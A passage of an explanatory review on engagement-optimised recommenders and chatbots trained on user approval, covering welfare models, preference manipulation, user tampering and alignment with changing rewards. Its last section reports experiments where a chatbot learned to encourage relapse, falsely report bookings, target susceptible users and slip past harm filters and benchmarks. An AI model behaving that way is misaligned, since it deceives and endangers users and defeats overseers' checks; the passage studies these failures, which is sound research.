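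This check can falsely reassure the platform. At $p=0.5$, sessions of ten items are worth about 6.9 on average and sessions of one item are worth 1, because the long sessions are mostly those in which the user was very interested. Yet raising the pull from 0 to 0.5 lowered her average welfare from 5 to 4. Comparing versions of the feed is safer. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length. Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend looking for this pattern.

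Researchers can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. At $p=0.8$, a user wants five items and takes nine. The gap of four equals $p/(1-p)$, so researchers can use the gap to calculate $p$. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise the gap, because it is also zero for someone who never visits, and the best content for the user in the last column of the table has a gap of one item.

Counting the people who stay away also helps. Suppose the value of users' time is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. With no pull, everyone visits and takes five items on average. At $p=0.8$ and $v=2$, visitors take nine items, but only the 41% of users whose time is worth less than about 1.1 still come. Average session length nearly doubles, while total viewing falls by about a quarter. The drop in total viewing serves as a warning only if some users have better uses for their time. If everyone's time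 were worth 1, nobody would leave until the pull passed 5/6.

### Breaks

Some platforms insert reminders to take a break. In the two-selves model, a reminder is an item with no pull and no value that leaves the user's interest intact. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of its parts. If a tenth of the items are reminders and the rest have $p=0.8$, $q=0.8$ and $v=2$, sessions shrink from 9 items to 8.1, including the reminders, and welfare rises from 1 to 1.9. If $p$ is 0.1 instead, the reminders lower welfare from 4.9 to 4.3, because they mostly interrupt people who are enjoying themselves. Autoplay does the opposite of a reminder by removing a moment when the reflective self could step in.

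Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, treat interest as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. Their equations come from ecology, where they describe predators and prey. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a user asks the system for content, $z$ her interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ the share of requests that the system answers by suggesting a break:

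$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\lambda\big(\beta z(1-b)-\alpha\big),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=z\big(\gamma(1-z)-\delta\lambda(1-b)\big)$$

Good recommendations bring her back more often, at a strength of $\beta$, while her habit of visiting fades at rate $\alpha$. Use drains her interest at a rate set by $\delta$, and it recovers at a rate set by $\gamma$. In the long run, requests are most frequent when

$$b=\max\left(1-\frac{2\alpha}{\beta},\,0\right)$$

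If $\alpha/\beta=0.4$, the system should suggest a break in response to a fifth of requests. Requests are then 4% higher than with no breaks. But $\lambda$ includes the requests that end in a break, and the number of items she receives, $\lambda(1-b)$, is 17% lower. A company would need to be clear about whether it was maximising requests or items.

In tests on simulated users based on real film ratings, the learned break schedule increased long-term engagement by 6.0% compared with a system without breaks. A simple rule that scheduled a break whenever use passed a fixed limit gained 5.7% when Saig and Rosenfeld picked the best limit in hindsight. They assume that sustained engagement and well-being go together, so their model cannot represent a user who would be better off visiting less.

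*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tests a pair of bandit algorithms on simulated users. One bandit earns a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The other earns a point when she avoids the content and loses one when she uses it for too long. The simulated users have both a habitual and a goal-directed way of deciding. With an engagement-only recommender, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up using it compulsively. Adding the second bandit reduced compulsive use, but many users left altogether. When both bandits learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. The result depends on the researchers' own label for which sessions are too long. A real platform would first have to find that threshold, which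 may differ from person to person.

### Creators who respond to the ranking

So far we have assumed that the platform picks from a fixed stock of content. But people who make videos or write headlines notice what gets recommended and change their work in response. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game in which each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to rely on tricks such as clickbait. Quality takes much more effort than tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks make users worse off.

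Their game can represent the two-selves model if creators choose how much real interest and impulsive pull to build into their content. Let $x=q/(1-q)$ be the number of items the user wants after the first, and $y=p/(1-p)$ the number she takes on impulse. With $v=2$ and $W=1$ as before, session length is $1+x+y$ and welfare is $1+x-y$. Two creators compete for one slot worth 1 to the winner. Building in interest lowers a creator's payoff by $x$, while building in pull doesn't lower it.

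If the platform picks the item that gives the longest session, each creator adds pull until the user is about to leave, at $y=1+x$, because a creator who adds less risks losing the slot to a rival. If the platform picks at random, neither creator has a reason to do anything, and the user gets one mildly worthwhile item. The table gives the average results when all users are alike.

| How the platform picks | Interest $x$ | Pull $y$ | Session length | Welfare |
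|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest session | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Most real interest | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement gets creators to invest as much in real interest as ranking by interest does, but the pull they add cancels the benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are identical and content made with no effort is better for them than their alternatives, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. If such content isn't better than their alternatives, both methods leave users with zero welfare.

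Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking does better than random choice, and others in which it does worse. In their example, it does better when the types are fairly similar. One likely reason is that creators who want to keep the less tolerant users have to use fewer tricks, so the more tolerant users still gain something.

They also find that when tricks take more effort, the average quality of what identical users consume falls, because creators put more of their effort into the tricks. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game them. But higher quality may not help the user. In the table, tricks take no effort and quality is as high as under the ideal ranking, yet her welfare is still zero.

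The zero comes from assuming that users know before they consume an item whether it will leave them worse off, and that the platform recommends only items that won't. Real clickbait works because people find out too late, so their losses could be larger. The model could also overstate the harm, because its creators compete only once. A newspaper that expects to need its readers next year has a reason to use less clickbait.

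Immorlica and colleagues checked one prediction, that content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality, on tweets rated by 1,730 people. They used the tweet author's anger as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality, and found a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because likes are themselves an engagement signal, so the correlation may only show that angry tweets get more likes. The data also don't test whether random recommendation would be better for users.

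### Content that draws a reaction

Even when the reward measures welfare perfectly, what users see can also depend on how the algorithm handles missing feedback. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) considers a bandit algorithm whose feedback is accurate but doesn't always arrive. For example, an angry post may draw a comment half the times it is shown, and a useful explanation of tax rules only one time in ten.

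One method is to keep showing an option until someone reacts, then pass that reaction to an ordinary bandit. Suppose it takes 200 reactions to establish that an item is worse than the best one. This method will show the furious post about 400 times before dropping it and the tax explanation about 2,000 times, even if the two are equally bad. A second method shows each chosen option for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to get a reaction almost certainly, and so shows the two items about equally often. A third uses longer blocks of rounds for options that draw more reactions. In the version Dai and colleagues analyse, block length is proportional to one plus the reaction rate, so the furious post's blocks are 36% longer than the tax explanation's.

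All three methods eventually learn which option is best, and their average regret per round goes to zero. A designer who compares them by regret alone could therefore unknowingly pick one that spreads furious posts. The user might not mind, since the model already includes her enjoyment. Dai and colleagues are concerned about harm to others, for instance when her angry replies appear in other people's feeds or creators learn that provocation is rewarded.

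When the options are fixed, the learner shows inferior items less and less, so over a long run the effect on those items becomes a small part of the total. The effect matters more on a news page, where new stories keep arriving and the learner never finishes ruling out the inferior ones.

The model also assumes that whether a user reacts to a showing doesn't depend on how much she liked it. People who are delighted or annoyed are probably more likely to press a button, which would bias the feedback as well as reduce it. A designer may also score silence as zero instead of treating it as missing data. Suppose 10% of users rate one answer and 60% of those raters like it, while 50% rate another answer and 40% of those raters like it. The first answer gets a thumbs-up in 6% of showings and the second in 20%, so a learner that scores silence as zero will rank the second higher, even if the ratings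 represent everyone's opinion.

### Return visits as evidence of welfare

People may stay in a session on impulse but think harder about whether to come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to estimate welfare from the timing of return visits. It considers the two-selves model too crude for this purpose because that model only lets users visit or quit, not change how often they visit.

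In their model, every session makes another visit more likely for a while. The boost has an impulsive part that fades quickly and a part due to real benefit that fades slowly. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left(a_{t'}\,\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+u_{t'}\,\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right),\qquad \beta_1>\beta_2$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over past sessions. The session at time $t'$ directly triggers $a_{t'}$ further visits on average through impulse and $u_{t'}$ through benefit. Agarwal and colleagues use $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$ in their main experiments. Suppose time is in days, and compare a purely impulsive session with a purely useful one, each of which triggers a quarter of a visit. Immediately afterwards, the impulsive session raises the visit rate by 1 a day and the useful one by 0.25. A day later,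 the figures are 0.02 and 0.09. The platform can tell the two apart by when the user returns, even though they bring her back equally often.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard statistical method recovers both parts and which kinds of content produce each. The proof needs the two rates of decay to differ, and it makes three further assumptions:

- The boosts depend in a simple, linear way on known features of the content.
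- What the user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before.
- The content varies enough to separate the effects of its features, and there is some period during which the feed stays the same.

The second assumption is a serious obstacle for these systems. A feed that updates after each visit shows content that depends on past visits, so the proof doesn't cover it. A platform could collect suitable data by showing some users content chosen independently of their behaviour, but those users' feeds would be less relevant.

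The method has worked only on synthetic data generated by the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues studied how the gap between the decay rates affects accuracy, using 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. When the two rates were equal, the estimates of what was impulsive and what was useful had very large errors. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions, so a platform would have to pool data from many similar people, an option Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

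The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but treating the slow effect as welfare is a further assumption. A good flat-hunting site may lose its users for years because it found them a flat. Someone who plays an online slot machine every evening for ten years also shows a lasting effect, which the method would count as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model and cite evidence that satisfaction and retention tend to go together. Their model also keeps each user's tastes fixed, so it can't distinguish users who return because the service meets a need from those who return because it created the need.

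## Theory and simulation: learners that change what users want

A feed can bring people back by serving a taste they already had or by giving them a new one, which is called an induced preference shift. The bandit theorems assume that these shifts don't happen, and the two-selves model keeps tastes fixed. The models below allow the shifts, but in nearly all of these models the researchers decide how simulated users' tastes respond to what they see. The results therefore show what a learner would do if real people responded that way.

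### What a learner gains by planning ahead

Suppose a reader clicks on 7% of stories about the town council and 6% of stories about a celebrity trial. Each trial story she sees raises her click rate for such stories by half a percentage point, up to 12%, while her rate for council stories stays the same. A learner that maximises only the next click always shows her council stories and gets an average of 7 clicks from 100 visits. A learner that plans over all 100 visits always shows her trial stories. It averages fewer clicks than the first learner on each of the first two visits, catches up in total by the fifth and finishes with an average of 11.6.

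The planner is rewarded for clicks, and changing her taste brings more of them, though changing it is not the planner's goal. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes produce more clicks than others: a site may have more content for them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

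The learner that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change the user, so it never gives up a click now to do so, but it doesn't avoid changing her either. The page in the opening section changed her just by leading with trial stories, which started slightly ahead.

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*). A recommender can cause it by changing its users' interests or by driving some users away. If moderate readers leave a site that leads with inflammatory stories, the average click rate on those stories rises even though no reader's interests have changed. Such shifts are not always harmful, since a collision warning can prevent the crash it predicts.

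### How training can bring the incentive back

A designer might try to prevent manipulation by making the learner short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test whether this works. At each step the learner cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1, so constant cooperation earns 1/2 more per step than constant defection. A learner that counts only its present reward should still defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

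They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. At set intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from its present reward. But a copy that had been cooperating was receiving the benefits when the procedure compared scores, so it was more likely to be kept. The copies often ended up cooperating when the population was large or when the intervals were shorter, which gave the procedure more chances to select.

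Even a single learner could fail the test. Krueger and colleagues tried *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80–90% of steps. They explain that the learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2.

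Their second simulation represents a news site. At each step, a user arrives, and the system predicts which kind of article she will click on and puts that kind at the top. The simulation is designed so that her interest in the top article's topic always rises, and users of her type become more or less likely to visit depending on how much that article interests them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but also changed users' interests more and replaced the audience faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a weak prototype might pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

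Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from its choices. This largely worked in the game but not on the news site.

The same kind of selection could happen at a company that trains every version of its recommender on the next click, then keeps the version with the highest engagement over several weeks. If one version happens to shift users' tastes in a way that raises engagement, the company is more likely to keep it.

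### Polarising simulated readers

*User tampering* means influencing users' preferences or opinions to earn more reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; earlier version 2021) gives a test for it, which compares a recommender with the same recommender trained in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the real recommender is exploiting user tampering.

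In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user and earns a point for each click. It can choose an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five simulated users start with these click rates:

| User | Left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
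| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposite side, her click rate for articles from her own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the click rate capped at 75%. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

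Suppose each opposing article multiplies the rate by 1.1. Seven right-wing articles then raise the strong-left user's rate from 40% to the limit. Those seven get only 0.7 clicks on average, but the remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, get about 17. The total is about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if all 30 recommendations are left-wing.

The recommender learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run inferring their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles and the second half showing them mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist, so it served her existing preferences. It used the same strategies on users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

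A much cruder recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the run (ten choices), then stuck to the one with the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on tampering when a safer policy got about as many clicks. But about three of the crude recommender's ten random choices come from the opposing side, so it polarises users too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of either recommender's clicks came from polarisation.

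The strategy also depends on the assumed rule for how users change. If opposing articles made users more moderate, showing them would reduce clicks both immediately and later. In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) went further and deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation happens now or that current systems are capable of it.

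### Estimating a shift before launch

A company would want to know how a new recommender will change its users before any of them see it. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 to estimate this from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose:

1. Train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from her history, so that those preferences predict her next choice.
2. Let the new recommender pick a set of items for her.
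3. Use the inferred preferences to simulate her choice, and add it to her history.
4. Repeat the last two steps, and watch where her preferences go.

The method requires a rule for how preferences lead to choices, but not advance knowledge of how preferences change. Without that rule, a new pattern of clicks could mean either new preferences or a new way of choosing.

The tests used logs from simulated users. Each user's preferences and each item were represented as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer its direction was to that of her preferences. Her preferences moved towards those she expected the feed to satisfy, though she also gave weight to her existing ones. Carroll and colleagues made users in one part of the circle choose less randomly, so that a recommender could increase engagement by manipulating users' preferences towards that part.

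To decide which changes to worry about, they define *safe shifts*, changes that they trust enough to use as a reference. They measure how far a recommender departs from one by

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item she chose, $u_t$ is her preferences at that point and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have been under the safe shift. If an item scores 1 by her present preferences and 0 by the safe ones, it adds 1 to the distance. They use two references: her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a feed that chose at random, which they call *natural* shifts.

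The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of the three scores in this table, while the others maximise only the first. Each figure is the total per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
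| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner got the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they chose items that their earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept the planner's users much closer to both references but reduced its engagement by 30%. Some of that improvement was bound to happen, since training optimised the scores in the table.

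Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the penalised planner on the model learned from logs, its three scores added up to 15.5, nearly as much as before. But the learned model was less reliable for evaluating planners. It estimated the unpenalised planner's score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised planner higher, but a company that relied on the score alone would have missed that users were making choices that went against their natural preferences.

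### When the reward function itself changes

Penalties of this kind require a decision about which version of the user to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make that decision explicit. The usual model of a learner that plans ahead, a *Markov decision process*, has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set $\Theta$ of the person's possible states of mind, each with its own reward function:

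$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle,\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

An action can now change both the world and the person who judges it. In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a believer if it showed them and has his original views if it didn't.

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
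|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, much as a feed adds up clicks. Over two steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

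Bob's two selves disagree about what the system should do, and no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling such disagreements.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob if the run lasts at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even in one step, because the believer approves |
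| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a believer for good if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still push people into changes they come to regret |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Forbids teaching or therapy that changes what people want |
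| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, which pays now and costs trust later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still turn the person against it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The last notion requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function. A policy that meets this requirement can be chosen if no other policy that meets it does better on one reward function without doing worse on another. Bob's original self prefers inaction to any amount of conspiracy content, so the system must do nothing.

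An assistant judged by a user's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't start without encouragement. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the old Derek would have approved. Natural shifts reward fails here too, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

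Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates an incentive to use clickbait, whose downside appears only later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

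Their most troubling example uses the same numbers as Bob's but tells a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana but that the feed should leave Bob alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can give both answers.

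### Which preferences to measure against

Suppose a music service keeps playing jazz to a listener who has only ever liked pop. Six months later she loves jazz and is glad she discovered it. This is a large shift from her initial preferences, and a recommender penalised for such shifts would avoid it. Her new taste probably also differs from what she would have liked after using a random feed, because hearing jazz once in 50 songs would not have been enough for her to acquire it.

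Users' initial preferences are the simpler reference, since using them doesn't require guessing how preferences would have changed without the system. But measuring against them counts all growth as damage. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues called this reference very crude and said they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same.

Using natural drift as the reference allows for growth, but natural drift is hard to define. A person without a news app still reads a newspaper and argues with friends, which is very different from scrolling through random articles. In the 2022 simulation, the random feed also moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the planner, so using that feed as the reference means trusting its influence.

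Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both references ignore what users think of the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recommender that taught him to like them would help him, and protecting his dislike would leave him with a preference he doesn't want.

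People also care how their preferences change. The jazz listener may be happy to have come to like jazz by listening to it, but might object if the service had hidden her pop songs to wear her down. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell users how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they could correct mistakes, such as when someone watched a run of 1970s musicals by accident.

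Clicks can't reveal users' meta-preferences, because a guilty pleasure and an ordinary one look the same in a log. Asking users could also fail because, as Ashton and Franklin admit, a recommender could change their meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but how hard they are to manipulate is unknown.

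Recent work tends to agree that someone has to judge the change in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that reflect careful thought, from changes that a system might ignore. It concludes that designers need to know what caused a change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that ParetoUD becomes trivial unless designers add a standard for evaluating preference change. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), even personalised assistants tend to treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target.

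The rival references could still be useful together. A comparison with a random feed can flag large shifts without asking anyone, and the affected users can then say whether they welcome the change. This would quickly identify the jazz listener's shift as acceptable. Bob's case would stay difficult because, as a believer, he also welcomes what happened to him.

### When the learner causes the changes it detects

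The regret guarantees for sliding windows, discounting and restarts do not apply when showing a story can change how much a reader likes it. Many of the bounds also depend on the number of changes, which the theorems take as given. Two learners choosing stories for the same page could cause different numbers of changes, so the one with the smaller bound would not necessarily do better.

In an extreme case, a new reader's first story settles her taste for good. If it is about one topic, she clicks on everything afterwards, and if it is about the other, she never clicks again. A learner that doesn't know which topic is which has an even chance of picking the wrong one. Over $T$ visits it loses about $T/2$ clicks on average compared with one that starts with the right topic, and exploration cannot reduce this loss. Yet its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best option at each moment,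 is at most one click, because after a bad start neither story would get a click.

Dynamic regret is also uninformative about the reader whose interest in the trial grows with exposure. The learner that always shows her the council has zero dynamic regret, because at every step she has a 7% chance of clicking on the council and a 6% chance of clicking on the trial. Yet it gets only 7 clicks, while the planner gets 11.6. Reinforcement learning theory can instead measure regret against the total reward of the best policy, which takes the effects of earlier choices into account. But the best policy for this reader shows her the trial 100 times, so a learner with low regret by that measure has learned to change her taste.

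If her growing interest in the trial triggers a restart, the learner discards the clicks that recorded her earlier taste. A designer who wanted to penalise departures from her initial preferences would have to store those clicks separately.

Forced exploration also changes what it measures, because each forced showing of a trial story raises her interest in it. Methods such as GLR-klUCB explore more after every restart, so if a change that the learner caused triggers a restart, the extra exploration could cause further changes.

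An alarm doesn't show whether the page caused the change. To find out, a site could run the same detector on a small, randomly chosen group of readers whose content doesn't depend on their clicks.

### From simulated users to real ones

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice. Newer work comes closer to real behaviour but still doesn't measure this.

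*SimUSER* (2025) replaces hand-written simulated users with language models that play film viewers. In one test, the recommender offered 50 of these agents only action and horror films. The agents rated 500 randomly selected films after scrolling through 5, 20 and 50 pages. As the test went on, they tended to rate action and horror films higher, especially after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. This shift did not require a programmed rule for how exposure changes taste. But the language model may have inferred from a history full of horror films that it was playing a horror fan, rather than simulating a viewer who was acquiring the taste. *SimUSER* calls for validation on other datasets.

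Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Instead, late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. They explain that the campaign acted as forced exploration, revealing strong demand for the promoted content that routine behaviour would not have shown, and that the recommender changed its policy in response.

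On this explanation, the viewers already had the taste and the recommender only detected it. Weeks of extra exposure might also have strengthened the taste, but researchers can't tell from the engagement figures whether it did. They would need to measure what viewers wanted before and after the campaign in a way that didn't depend on what the feed was showing them.

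## Training experiments: language models rewarded for user approval

A chatbot writes its answers rather than picking from existing items as a feed does, so training it on users' approval can change both what it tells people and how it treats different people. In the experiments below, researchers train language models on thumbs-up ratings, heart reactions or satisfaction scores and examine how the models then behave. They worry mainly about *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

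### From a reaction to a new model

Developers often start by training a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how users will react to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one for Meta's assistant from "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to an answer. Their procedure was:

1. Collect a million answers with the conversations that led to them, and label each one 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't.
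2. Train the reward model to predict the probability of a heart.
3. Have the chatbot write four answers to a new prompt, and score each with the reward model.
4. Adjust the chatbot so that the highest-scoring answer becomes more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.
5. Repeat the last two steps on more prompts.

Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data.

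Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on rated conversations. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the chatbot to imitate the well-rated ones. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation*, or KTO, also makes the badly rated ones less likely. It suits feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because it doesn't need ratings of two answers to the same prompt.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

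In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on four kinds of task. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers used KTO to update the chatbot on those ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

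| Task | What tends to earn approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool has failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
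| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and booking tasks, approval was a poor measure of benefit from the start. In the task with risky choices, the chatbot could also influence its own reward, because its advice changed what the user did and her experience affected her later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

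It is unrealistic to assume that every user would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so a further experiment repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users, only some of whom approved of harmful answers. The background text described those who approved as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on the text calling anyone gullible.

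A hypothetical calculation shows how treating the two groups differently raises the approval rate. Suppose the 2% approve of harmful answers 90% of the time and proper ones 20% of the time, while everyone else approves of proper answers 90% of the time and harmful ones 20% of the time. Giving everyone proper advice earns approval in 88.6% of conversations, and giving everyone harmful advice earns it in 21.4%. Giving each group the answers it prefers raises the figure to 90%. An engineer watching only the overall approval rate would see the 1.4-point gain over proper advice for all, but not which users produced it.

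Giving a model information about a user can make it agree with her more, even without further training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 existing models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before her question. The models' rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

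### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from reporting bookings it hadn't made. The chatbot learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, and the filter often missed these answers. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but training on the remaining borderline ones was enough to teach the harmful behaviour.

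Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training could even improve its scores without fixing the behaviour. To detect the problem, a test has to include the kind of user who triggers the bad advice, and a general benchmark may not include any such users.

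Asking the chatbot to reason before answering didn't prevent the harm either. In its written reasoning, the chatbot usually justified the bad advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrives at an answer.

### How few biased users it takes

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased feedback in one setting makes a model dishonest in others. They simulated therapy conversations between Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and users who were either well-intentioned or biased towards harmful advice. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the 10,000 conversations that users rated highest, out of about 20,000. For KTO, they also used the 10,000 rated lowest.

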